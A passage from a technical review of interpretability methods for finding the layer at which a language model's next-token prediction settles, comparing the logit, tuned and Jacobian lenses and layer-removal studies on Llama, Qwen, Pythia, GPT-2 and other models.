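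The two models look alike late in the network and very different in the middle. But an accuracy of 40% across several middle layers doesn't mean that 40% of the predictions have settled, because the correct 40% could be different prompts at each layer. In that case, few of them would pass a stays rule. Measuring how many have settled requires following each prompt across the layers before averaging.

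### A change near the middle of Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, combined measurements of the residual stream with the logit lens. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, using ten random grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to disturbances in a model's layers.

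The length of each layer's update, divided by the length of the residual stream it joins, stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and grows again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for the attention sublayers.

Some decline with depth is expected. In an untrained model, each attention part or MLP receives a normalized input, so their outputs all have about the same expected length, while the stream they are added to keeps growing. If all updates were equally long and at right angles to each other, the ratio would be 0.23 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Training can offset this decline by giving later layers larger weights, although weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, works against that. None of these effects would produce a sudden drop at the middle, so the drop needs another explanation.

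Csordás and colleagues then took the cosine between each update and the residual stream it is added to. The cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers, and is mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the model. Around the middle it changes sharply to positive. They interpret a cosine of zero as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine as strengthening one. By this interpretation, the first half of the model collects and replaces information, and the second half strengthens what is already there. Random updates would have a cosine near zero throughout, so at least the signs are a product of training.

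The paper gives two limits to this reading:

- Models may store many features in overlapping directions (researchers call this superposition), so the simple picture of separate features at right angles may not apply.
- If a layer writes a new feature while erasing or strengthening an old one, the new feature doesn't show up in the cosine.

The cosine between an update and the stream can mislead. Suppose the stream has two features, (1, 1). The update (1, −1) strengthens one feature and erases the other, but its cosine with the stream is zero, so it would count as writing something new. An update of (0.5, 0.5) plus 2 in a third, unused direction has a cosine of about 0.33, which suggests strengthening, although most of what it writes is new.

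The cosine between the stream before a layer and the stream after it is close to 1 nearly everywhere in Llama 3.1 70B, so comparing whole streams instead of updates would have hidden the change. The high cosine is partly a matter of arithmetic, since even an update at right angles to the stream and a sixth of its length gives a cosine of 0.986.

The logit lens results change at the same place, near the middle of the model, where KL divergence from the final output begins to fall and top-5 overlap begins to rise. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model is mainly refining the probabilities of the next token. Agreement with the final output only starts to improve at the middle, so these results don't show that predictions have settled by then. Skipping the later layers also still changes the current token's prediction.

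The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Small updates that point along the residual stream barely change its direction, so the logit lens will tend to give similar readouts from one layer to the next. The lens curves mainly add information about whether those small changes affect the unembedding's output. And all four curves for this model come from the same ten problems.

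The paper repeats the measurements on other models. The drop in update size also appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. Later layers contribute more steadily in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B is a clear exception to the drop because it uses all its layers, with the early ones contributing less than the late ones. The cosine pattern appears in every Llama and Qwen model the paper tested. These results suggest that a sharp drop in update size is not a general property of large models, while the change in the cosine's sign may be common to these two families.

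### Three depths for the same model

It is easy to see a change "near the middle" on a plot, but comparing models requires a rule for where it happens. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the measurements above into three such rules. They define a model's effective depth as one of the following:

- the layer where the cosine between updates and the stream goes from negative to positive, after averaging the values for whole layers, attention parts and MLPs
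- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's top-5 overlap with the final output first exceeds 0.3

They applied the rules to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The table shows GSM8K results for the base models before the slash and, after it, for versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long written reasoning of its R1 model. The two smallest base models are specialized for math. Layer numbers start at 0.

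| Size | Number of layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 | 22 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11 / 16 | 23 / 24 | 24 / 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 39 | 45 / 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 / 42 | 57 / 55 | 59 / 58 |

For the 32B base model, effective depth is 46, 57 or 59, depending on the rule. The lowest and highest values differ by 13 layers, a fifth of the model. The share of layers that only refine the output is more than a quarter by the cosine rule and about a sixteenth by top-5 overlap.

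The rules give different depths because they use different criteria. The cosine rule only marks a change in how layers write to the stream and doesn't require agreement with the final output. When the curve runs close to zero, a small shift can also move the crossing by several layers. That may be why the 7B base model has a depth of 11 on GSM8K but 16 on both of the other datasets.

The KL rule does compare the readout with the final output, but its threshold is loose. If the maximum is 12 nats, the threshold is 6. When the final output puts all its probability on one token, a layer can pass even though its readout gives that token a probability of only 0.25%.

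The threshold also depends on the layer with the highest KL divergence, so a very high value in an early layer can distort the measured depth. If the divergence is extremely high at layer 0 and falls by more than half at layer 1, the rule gives a depth of 1, even if the curve then stays flat for another twenty layers. This may explain why the table lists a KL depth of 1 for the 1.5B reasoning model on GSM8K, but 20 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 24 on AIME24, a set of competition math problems. The model's other two measures barely change between datasets.

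Early readouts can differ between models for reasons unrelated to settling. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, reports that under the logit lens, early layers of smaller models often predict the input token as the next token, while those of larger models don't. They could not tell whether the models or the lens caused the difference. A readout that gives the input token high probability would raise the maximum KL divergence, making it easier for the divergence to fall to half that maximum.

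A top-5 overlap of 0.3 means that the readout contains, on average, 1.5 of the final top five tokens, not necessarily including the top one. Since the 32B base model first passes this level at layer 59, most of its agreement on the top five appears in roughly the last five layers. So even at the latest of the three depths, the prediction has not settled in any strict sense.

However, a late rise in top-5 overlap is not in itself evidence of a late decision. The top five tokens are the extremes of a long list, and two such lists share their extremes only when they are very closely related. For the baseline of equal contributions at right angles, with 50,000 normally distributed logits, a rough calculation gives a top-5 overlap of only about 0.1 at half depth, 0.27 at three quarters and 0.5 at nine tenths. The curve climbs steeply near the end even though the baseline's layers all behave the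 same way. It would pass 0.3 at about 78% of depth. The 32B model passes 0.3 later, at 94%, but updates that grow with depth would also delay the crossing.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "exhibit some instability", particularly the two that use the logit lens, which makes their comparisons less certain. They report that deeper models have more effective layers but that the share of effective layers stays about the same. By the cosine rule, the share for the base models fits that description well on HellaSwag, where it ranges from 0.58 to 0.69, but not on GSM8K, where it ranges from 0.43 to 0.73. The two logit lens measures rise somewhat with model size.

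The comparison with reasoning models is more reliable. Apart from the outlier, the reasoning versions differ from their base models by at most five layers in either direction on GSM8K, and by no more than two in the two largest sizes under the lens measures. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write out more steps rather than because they compute more deeply at each step. The evidence covers only models that learned long reasoning through further training of an existing model. Such training may leave what each layer does mostly unchanged, so the result might not apply to a model that learned to reason in some other way.

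### Rarer words settle later

The studies so far measure whatever tokens occur in a dataset, so they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the words in it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) keeps the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. It uses five Pythia models, which have 6 to 24 layers and public training data.

In this copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should predict the target, which followed those five words the first time. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common words in the training data. The words are all lowercase, and the bands are matched for word length. The smallest model often failed, but the others ranked the target first at least 93% of the time in every band.

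Under the logit lens, output distributions converge between 0.61 and 0.90 of a model's depth. In all five models, the rarest band converges later than the most common one. The delay is about 8% of depth in Pythia-160m and 28% in Pythia-1.4b, or nearly 7 of the latter's 24 layers. These fractions aren't directly comparable with the effective depths above, which depend on their own thresholds. Comparing bands within each model is more informative because the task, model and readout are the same and only the words differ.

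The rest of the paper suggests that models do not do more work to copy rare words. For each band, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that is enough to do the task. The circuits contained different connections but were largely interchangeable. Adding connections found in only one band's circuit improved copying in the other bands nearly as much as in that band.

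A more direct test supported the same conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, doing this at the most effective layer switched the output to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whichever bands the prompts came from. In the first three layers, similar swaps between prompts from the same band never changed the output to the new target. The information needed to produce the target therefore takes a form that later layers can use regardless of how common the word is.

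The delay could arise even if the model processes rare and common words the same way. If early readouts favor common words whatever the prompt, a rare target starts further behind its nearest rival. Suppose the copying heads affect every target equally, so that its logit gains 1 per layer relative to the rival's. A target that starts 3 logits behind then catches up three layers later than one that starts level.

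The shape of the curve also depends little on most of the network. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections in a circuit and replaced the activations passing through the rest with those from a prompt without the repetition, the convergence point moved by less than 0.05 of the model's depth. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits contain on average 2.8% of all connections. For a task this narrow, the curve mostly reflects a small mechanism, but on ordinary text it would combine the effects of many mechanisms, which may finish at different layers.

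To check whether the logit lens is simply worse at reading rare words from earlier layers, the researchers trained a tuned lens, one of the fitted readouts, for each model. Rare words still converged later in all five models, and the delay was between 0.73 and 1.25 times as long as under the logit lens. The exact sizes are uncertain because the researchers trained the tuned lenses on random tokens rather than the copying prompts, but the delay itself doesn't depend on using an unfitted lens.

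## Readouts fitted separately to each layer

Bayat Makou and colleagues' tuned-lens check addresses the problem nostalgebraist raised about rotated vectors. A DLA curve may be low in the middle layers because of mismatched coordinates, even if the computation is further along than the curve suggests.

An invented model with a residual stream of two numbers and no final norm shows the problem. Its unembedding columns are (1, 0) for "Italy" and (−1, 0) for "Spain". After layer 5, the stream is (0, 3) if the answer is Italy and (0, −3) if it is Spain. Layer 6, the last one, adds the second number to the first, which gives (3, 3) or (−3, −3). On a prompt about Italy, the logit difference is 0 after layer 5 and 6 after layer 6, so DLA attributes all of it to layer 6. This is arithmetically correct because layer 6 wrote the vector that produced the difference, but the stream already distinguished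 the two countries after layer 5. Layer 6 only copied that information into the first number, which is the one the unembedding uses.

Some trained models behave as if they had this problem through much of their depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) applied the logit lens to two open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token. On the Colosseum prompt, such a layer would predict that "of" comes after "of". This is possibly because the stream still contains the input token's embedding, which in many models resembles that token's unembedding column. Cumulative DLA ranks tokens in the same order as the logit lens (apart from the effect of the final norm's bias), so it would fail in the same way. A top-token curve for these models could stay near zero for half the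 network, whatever the layers were doing.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identified two reasons for the mismatch. The logit lens leaves out the later layers' updates, which may be far from zero on average, and the model may rely on that average as a constant. The directions in which the residual stream varies most also change with depth. In Pythia-12b, for example, two entries with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's variation from then on.

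The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

tuned lens at layer l = logit lens applied to (A × residual stream + b)

Each layer has its own square matrix A and its own vector b. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final output, while the model stays frozen. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next token, training does not push the lens to learn facts that are absent from the model. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in all, mostly from held-out portions of the models' training data.

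In the invented model, a matrix that adds the second number to the first would make the correct answer readable after layer 5. The improvement was also large on real models. For one passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, where the logit lens gave none. The tuned lens also predicted the actual next token better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models.

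Fitting a separate readout to each layer also removed much of the logit lens's consistent bias toward some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each layer's readout over many positions and comparing it with the average final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers when the logit lens was used. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

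A fitted map might rely on patterns in the residual stream that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most, then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia-410m, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

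For each multiple-choice question, they also compared the layer after which Pythia-12b's top answer stopped changing with the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing, a measure that doesn't depend on the readout. Under the tuned lens, questions learned later in training tended to settle at later layers on all 11 tasks they reported, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks and the logit lens on three. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. This is some evidence that a fitted readout can place settling layers more meaningfully, at least for a model in which the logit lens is unreliable.

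### Linear shortcuts

The same month, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary linear regression to fit maps between layers. The researchers recorded the residual stream at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and found the matrix that best predicted the final residual stream from the stream at an earlier layer. The regression minimizes squared error in the stream itself, so it doesn't depend on the unembedding. It can fit directions that barely affect the logits, but it isn't directly trained to predict the winning token.

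In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token of the mapped stream matched the final top token in 28% to 45% of cases in early layers. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than for the logit lens. So even with four layers to go, the logit lens disagreed with the final top token at a fifth of positions or more, although it is supposed to work well on this model.

The difference was greater in BERT, a 24-layer model that fills in masked words. In the first ten layers, the unmapped readout almost never matched the model's final top token, but the mapped one matched it more than a quarter of the time from layer 3 onward. In a manual check, 85.4% of the mapped readout's top five words fitted the sentence grammatically, against 52.8% without the map.

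The shift can be measured in layers by letting each model stop as soon as its readout meets a criterion chosen to retain 95% accuracy. In this test, using the maps saved an additional 7.9% of GPT-2's layers and 5.4% of BERT's. These savings are much smaller than the gain in early match rates might suggest, because raising a match rate from near zero to 30% doesn't help meet a criterion that requires 95%.

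### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, estimate a map without training it to predict anything. Their question is how the final residual stream would change if the stream at an earlier layer changed slightly. For a small enough change, the effect is approximately linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over positions and prompts:

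J at layer l = average of (change in final residual stream ÷ change in residual stream at layer l)

The average includes effects on the same position and all later ones. The standard version uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. To read a layer, one multiplies the residual stream by J and applies the final norm and unembedding as usual.

In the invented model, raising the second number by 0.01 after layer 5 raises both final numbers by 0.01. J therefore turns (0, 3) into (3, 3), and the readout favors "Italy" by 6. At a single position, J combines the direct and indirect effects. Keeping only the direct effect makes J the identity matrix, which gives the logit lens again.

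The tuned lens can learn to use anything in the stream that correlates with the output. If the invented model had a third number that was high on prompts about Italy but unused by later layers, a tuned lens might rely on it, whereas J would give it no weight for either country. However, J is an average over contexts, so it can miss an operation that a later layer performs only in some contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens agreed best with the final output at every depth. The Jacobian lens agreed worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Its top-token accuracy was near zero in early layers, rose slowly from about 38% of the way through the model, and jumped in the last few layers. Judged by agreement with the final output, the prediction therefore appears to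 settle earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, and tends to appear to settle later with the Jacobian lens.

### Reading ahead

The tuned lens has the opposite weakness to the logit lens, because it can produce a prediction before the model has computed it. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can learn what later layers usually do with a state and produce their result before they have run. For example, a tuned lens trained on enough text could learn to map the embedding of "Barack", which no layer has processed yet, to "Obama". If "Obama" remains the top prediction at every later layer, the prediction would count as settled at layer 0, even if the model needs its layers to produce the name.

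The test that removed directions from Pythia-410m can't rule this out. Removing the direction for "Barack" would change both the lens's output and the model's, since the later layers use that information too. A high correlation shows that the lens and the model use the same information, but the later layers may still have to turn that information into an answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found this behavior on prompts where the model has to work out something it doesn't say. For one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", which was the output. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of depth onward. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments of words below 58%. A settling curve based on the tuned lens would put the answer before layers where another readout still showed "Mars".

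They then tested six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did in all six sets, and the tuned lens ranked them lowest overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, but the researchers read the layers in those sets at a period or a line break, where a readout trained on next tokens would be expected to show something uninformative. Interventions provide stronger evidence. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

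In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens without its constant vector b gave almost the same output as the logit lens. Nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement in those layers was therefore the same correction for every prompt. Such a correction can lower KL divergence just by favoring common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checks its own tuned-lens results for a frequency bias.

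A simple control would be to fit a readout with b alone and see how much of an early rise in agreement appears only when A is added, because agreement that b alone can produce is not evidence that the prediction has begun to form.

### When the plain readout answers the question

Fitted readouts also give up the additive structure that makes DLA useful. Write h for the residual stream before layer l and u for the layer's update. Before the final norm, the change in a tuned lens's readout across the layer comes from

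A(l) × u + (A(l) − A(l − 1)) × h + (b(l) − b(l − 1))

Only the first term depends on what the layer wrote. The other two come from the lens using different maps before and after the layer. Even on a prompt where layer l writes nothing, the readout can still change if the layer writes something on other prompts and training adjusted the map to suit them. A jump in a tuned-lens curve therefore can't simply be attributed to the layer where it appears. The logit lens uses the same map at every layer, so before the final norm the difference is just u.

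*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) raises a related objection, that researchers who train a lens have to understand the lens as well as the model. It compares intermediate layers using averages measured directly from the model's runs. It also cites earlier work in which predictions became readable late because the last few layers wrote them along the unembedding's directions, rather than because accumulated content turned toward those directions. If that is typical, a late rise in cumulative DLA often reflects real computation in the late layers. But the two explanations are hard to separate in a residual network, because even a layer that only translates an existing answer has to write something new.

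A more practical case for the logit lens comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change a model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a readout could identify the best layer for this. It tried all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B on five families of tasks and compared the best layer with the one each lens favored. The logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four families, while the tuned lens did so only in geography. For analogies, the logit lens picked the best layer, 24, while the tuned lens picked layer 21, where steering had only 8% of the effect. For arithmetic, the tuned lens picked a layer two too late, and steering there slightly reduced the intended effect.

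An added vector affects the output both directly and through any layers that follow, so the paper's conclusion that the logit lens "measures exactly what the steering mechanism uses" is too strong. But when only two or three layers remain, the direct route probably dominates, so a readout that ignores the indirect route does well. The logit lens is the right measure of how close a state is to being read out directly, and correcting its coordinates would make it measure something else. The steering result comes from one small model, though, and the same paper found that the logit lens failed in a Qwen model, scoring 0.002 on geography at layer 27, against 0.576 for the tuned lens.

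How much the choice of lens matters depends on the task. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens showed the mechanism that turns "best" into "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it starting six layers earlier. The tuned lens also raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found no sign that its results depended on the choice, but the check used only one random seed and a few of the layers.

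### The text used for fitting

*Sparse Readout Prism* tested whether the text used to fit a lens changes what the lens shows. It fitted one Jacobian lens to 100 English web texts and another to 100 Chinese web texts, then applied both to the same residual streams at the last position of 80 prompts. For Ministral-3-8B, it repeated this with a second, separate set of texts in each language to measure how much lenses differ when the language is the same and only the texts change.

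This is how often two lenses had different top tokens:

| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt, while lenses in the same language disagreed on at most 10%. More data didn't remove the effect in Qwen3.5-9B, where English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts with 100 texts each and on 54% to 79% with 300. The effect also appeared between languages that share an alphabet, with English and German lenses disagreeing on up to 87% of prompts even though the test excluded words that look alike in the two languages.

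Maps fitted by ridge regression, a method closely related to the linear shortcuts, have the same problem as Jacobian lenses. The English and Chinese maps disagreed on up to 94% of prompts. Yom Din and colleagues had reported that their maps carried over well to a second source of text, but they tested GPT-2 and BERT, both trained mainly on English.

Some of the disagreement is only between translations of the same word. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens at layer 26 of Qwen showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed the city's Chinese name. To measure how common this is, *Sparse Readout Prism* broke each top token's score into components shared across the vocabulary. When the top tokens differed, the largest component was the same in 44% of cases in Qwen and in 60% to 61% in Ministral. So the two lenses often picked up related content, but in many cases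 the difference may go beyond language.

In a settling curve based on the top token, two lenses count as disagreeing even when their top tokens are translations of each other. If the model finally outputs the Chinese name, a Chinese lens could place settling at layer 26 while an English one places it later. The disagreement rates in the table also limit how often the lenses can match the final output, since at most one of two different top tokens can match it. At layer 31 of 34 in Ministral, the lenses disagree on 64% of prompts in the first pair, so under the stays rule at least one lens must put the settling layer after 31 for those prompts. At layer 22, the average match rate of the two lenses can't exceed 50%.

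This affects comparisons between groups of prompts most. If a study finds that Chinese prompts settle later than English ones under a lens fitted to English, the lens alone could cause the difference. The same could happen with code and prose, or with rare and common subjects, although *Sparse Readout Prism* tested only languages. Refitting the lens on text from each group would show how much the result depends on the lens. Using more text of the same kind would not reveal this, because lenses fitted that way already agree with each other.

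Refitting the tuned lens takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of readouts in under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. For the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.5-9B, *Sparse Readout Prism* reports about 11 hours on one A40 for 100 prompts and estimates about 110 hours for the standard 1,000.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

A self-described beginner tried to replicate the Jacobian lens on an ordinary computer and found that it did worse than the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within the top 43.

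The implementation passed two checks. Replacing J with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed Jacobian matched the effect of perturbing the network. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but increasing this to 150 barely changed the results. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's early ranks by up to a factor of 20, but the lens still lost at every layer.

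This is consistent with the original paper, which also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the model's next token. The paper mainly claims that the lens reveals intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 experiment didn't test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the small versions of GPT-2 may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is meant to expose.

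Another GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens predicted upcoming tokens worse than the logit lens at every distance from one to five tokens, even though it averages over effects on later positions, which might be expected to help. In GPT-2 small, it gave the right token a log-probability about 8 to 9 nats lower. Part of this gap could be overconfidence, since log-probabilities heavily penalize a readout that is confident and wrong. A general tendency to make a word more likely is also different from a forecast that the word will appear soon. Still, the result gives no support for using the lens to locate predictions in small models.

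The experiment also found that the logit lens's good early ranks depended heavily on the final norm's bias, a constant that favors frequent tokens and is included in both lenses. Without the bias, the logit lens's median rank for the right token at layer 0 worsened from 43 to 910. Much of the apparent early prediction was a preference for common words regardless of the prompt.

There is some evidence that the Jacobian lens works on larger open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on one, and the English and Chinese lenses for Qwen3.5-9B both gave the right capital at an intermediate layer. These are single examples. Replicating the original claim would require comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on intermediate concepts across many prompts, which neither example does.

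## Removing layers and stopping early

The readouts described so far do not change the model's computation. Removing layers tests more directly whether a prediction has settled. If a prediction has settled after layer 30, it should stay the same when the model runs without the layers above 30.

For a single token, the logit lens already gives the result of this test. Layers 1 to 30 never use anything that higher layers compute, even at earlier positions, so the lens's top token after layer 30 is the token the shortened model would produce.

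Removing layers or stopping early tests more than the curve does when the model generates a whole answer. Each token the shortened model generates becomes part of its context, so one different token changes the context for every later token. If the shortened model agrees with the full model on 99% of tokens and its errors are independent, it reproduces a 100-token answer 37% of the time. At 95% agreement, that falls to 0.6%.

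Removing layers from the middle of the network also tests how the later layers respond to a residual stream that they would never receive in a normal run. A readout of a normal run cannot show this response.

Researchers leave layers out in three ways:

- *Skipping* runs the model without one layer and keeps all the others.
- *Deleting* removes a group of layers permanently, for every token.
- *Exiting early* stops at a layer that can differ from token to token.

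Results from one layer-removal experiment can't replace results from another. If layers 40 and 41 supply the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, while removing both could ruin the prediction.

### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn, on the ten math problems they also used for their curves. They first ran the model normally and recorded every layer's update. Then they ran it again with one layer, say layer 20, writing nothing, so that layer 21 received the stream as it stood before layer 20. For every later layer, they compared the updates from the two runs:

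relative change = length of (normal update − update with layer 20 skipped) ÷ length of normal update

A value of 0 means the later layer did the same thing without layer 20. They kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, because some late layers might matter only rarely. For the model's output, they measured the distance between the two lists of token probabilities (the square root of the sum of squared differences), which ranges from 0 to about 1.41.

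Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers' updates. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

Both results make sense if the second-half layers work independently of one another. Suppose ten layers each add 0.5 to the logit difference between "Italy" and "France", and each uses only information that was already in the stream at the model's midpoint. Skipping one layer leaves the other nine unchanged and lowers the difference from 5 to 4.5. Skipping all ten lowers it to 0. Csordás and colleagues call this work refinement, but the prediction depends on it.

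The result also suggests that DLA is more trustworthy in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B than in the first, because skipping a layer there is more likely to leave the later updates almost unchanged. When it does, the layer's indirect effect is small, and its direct contribution should be close to what the model would lose without it. The direct contribution is still an approximation, because small changes in thirty later updates can add up, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

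In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues picked a position in the text, skipped one layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured the effects only on later positions. Layers in the second half of the model had barely any effect, except for a few at the very top. This suggests that what these layers compute at a position affects almost only that position's own prediction. The Qwen 3 models showed the same pattern less strongly. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, every layer affected later tokens somewhat more, but the two halves still differed sharply.

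Taking the maximum over tokens strengthens the finding that second-half layers have little influence on later layers, since even the most affected token changed little. But it weakens the finding that all layers matter about equally to the output, because a single token with two nearly tied candidates could give a layer a high score even if skipping that layer changed no other prediction. An average over tokens would better test how much these layers matter on typical text.

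Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a similar division by altering the residual stream instead of skipping layers. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from May is". At each layer, they added a vector either to the starting month's position, to make it resemble a different month, or to the last position, to make it resemble states that lead to a different answer. Altering the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and altering the last position worked mainly in the last third.

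The first result supports Csordás and colleagues, because changing "May" in an upper layer should have no effect once the last position has the relevant information. The second is less informative because, close to the output, almost any vector that raises another month's logit will change the answer.

Csordás and colleagues still think it "seems wasteful" for a model to use half its layers to adjust probabilities, since most uses depend only on the top few tokens. Their argument is about what the layers could do if the model had learned to use them differently, and it doesn't imply that anyone can remove them from the existing model.

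### A small change that later layers amplify

Skipping every layer in turn is slow, so many researchers instead score each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, averaged over tokens. A layer with a low score barely changes the stream's direction, and these researchers treat it as unimportant.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this shortcut can fail completely. For any set of distinct inputs with given answers, and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has that score. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

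A small version of their construction has a stream of three numbers and no final norm. The model answers A if the first number is larger than the second and B if it is smaller, and the third number doesn't affect the answer. The correct answer is A.

| Step | Stream | Score of the layer | Stream without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
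| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | |
| Layer 3 adds 100 × the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 2 makes a tiny change, which layer 3 multiplies by a hundred. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to multiply, and the model answers B. Layer 1 turns the stream by almost a right angle but changes only a number that the answer doesn't depend on. Removing layer 1 gives a final stream of (101, 1, −100), and the answer is still A.

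DLA would not reveal layer 2's importance either. The final difference between the first two numbers is 100, of which the embedding contributes −1, layer 2 contributes 1 and layer 3 contributes 100. Removing layer 2 lowers the difference by 101, from 100 to −1, because layer 3's contribution disappears too.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not how often training produces one. To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The clearest case was layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low cosine score. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

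Over the 28 middle layers of each model, cosine scores were only loosely related to the changes in accuracy when layers were removed. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the scores account for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. The negative values mean that removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more. The analysis leaves out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important.

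The paper also reports that ranking layers by cosine score produced substantial errors, by its definition, in 53.6% of cases. The exact rank was wrong in 93.8% of cases, but this figure is less useful because a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and many layers probably differ too little in importance for their exact rank to mean much.

As a replacement, Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring accuracy directly:

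relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance accuracy) ÷ (full accuracy − chance accuracy)

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 85% to 55% on a test with four choices, the layer's relevance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. Accuracy below chance counts as chance, so the maximum relevance is 1. A negative value means the model does better without the layer. By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced performance by about 41% on a set of math problems and about 1% on a set of coding tasks.

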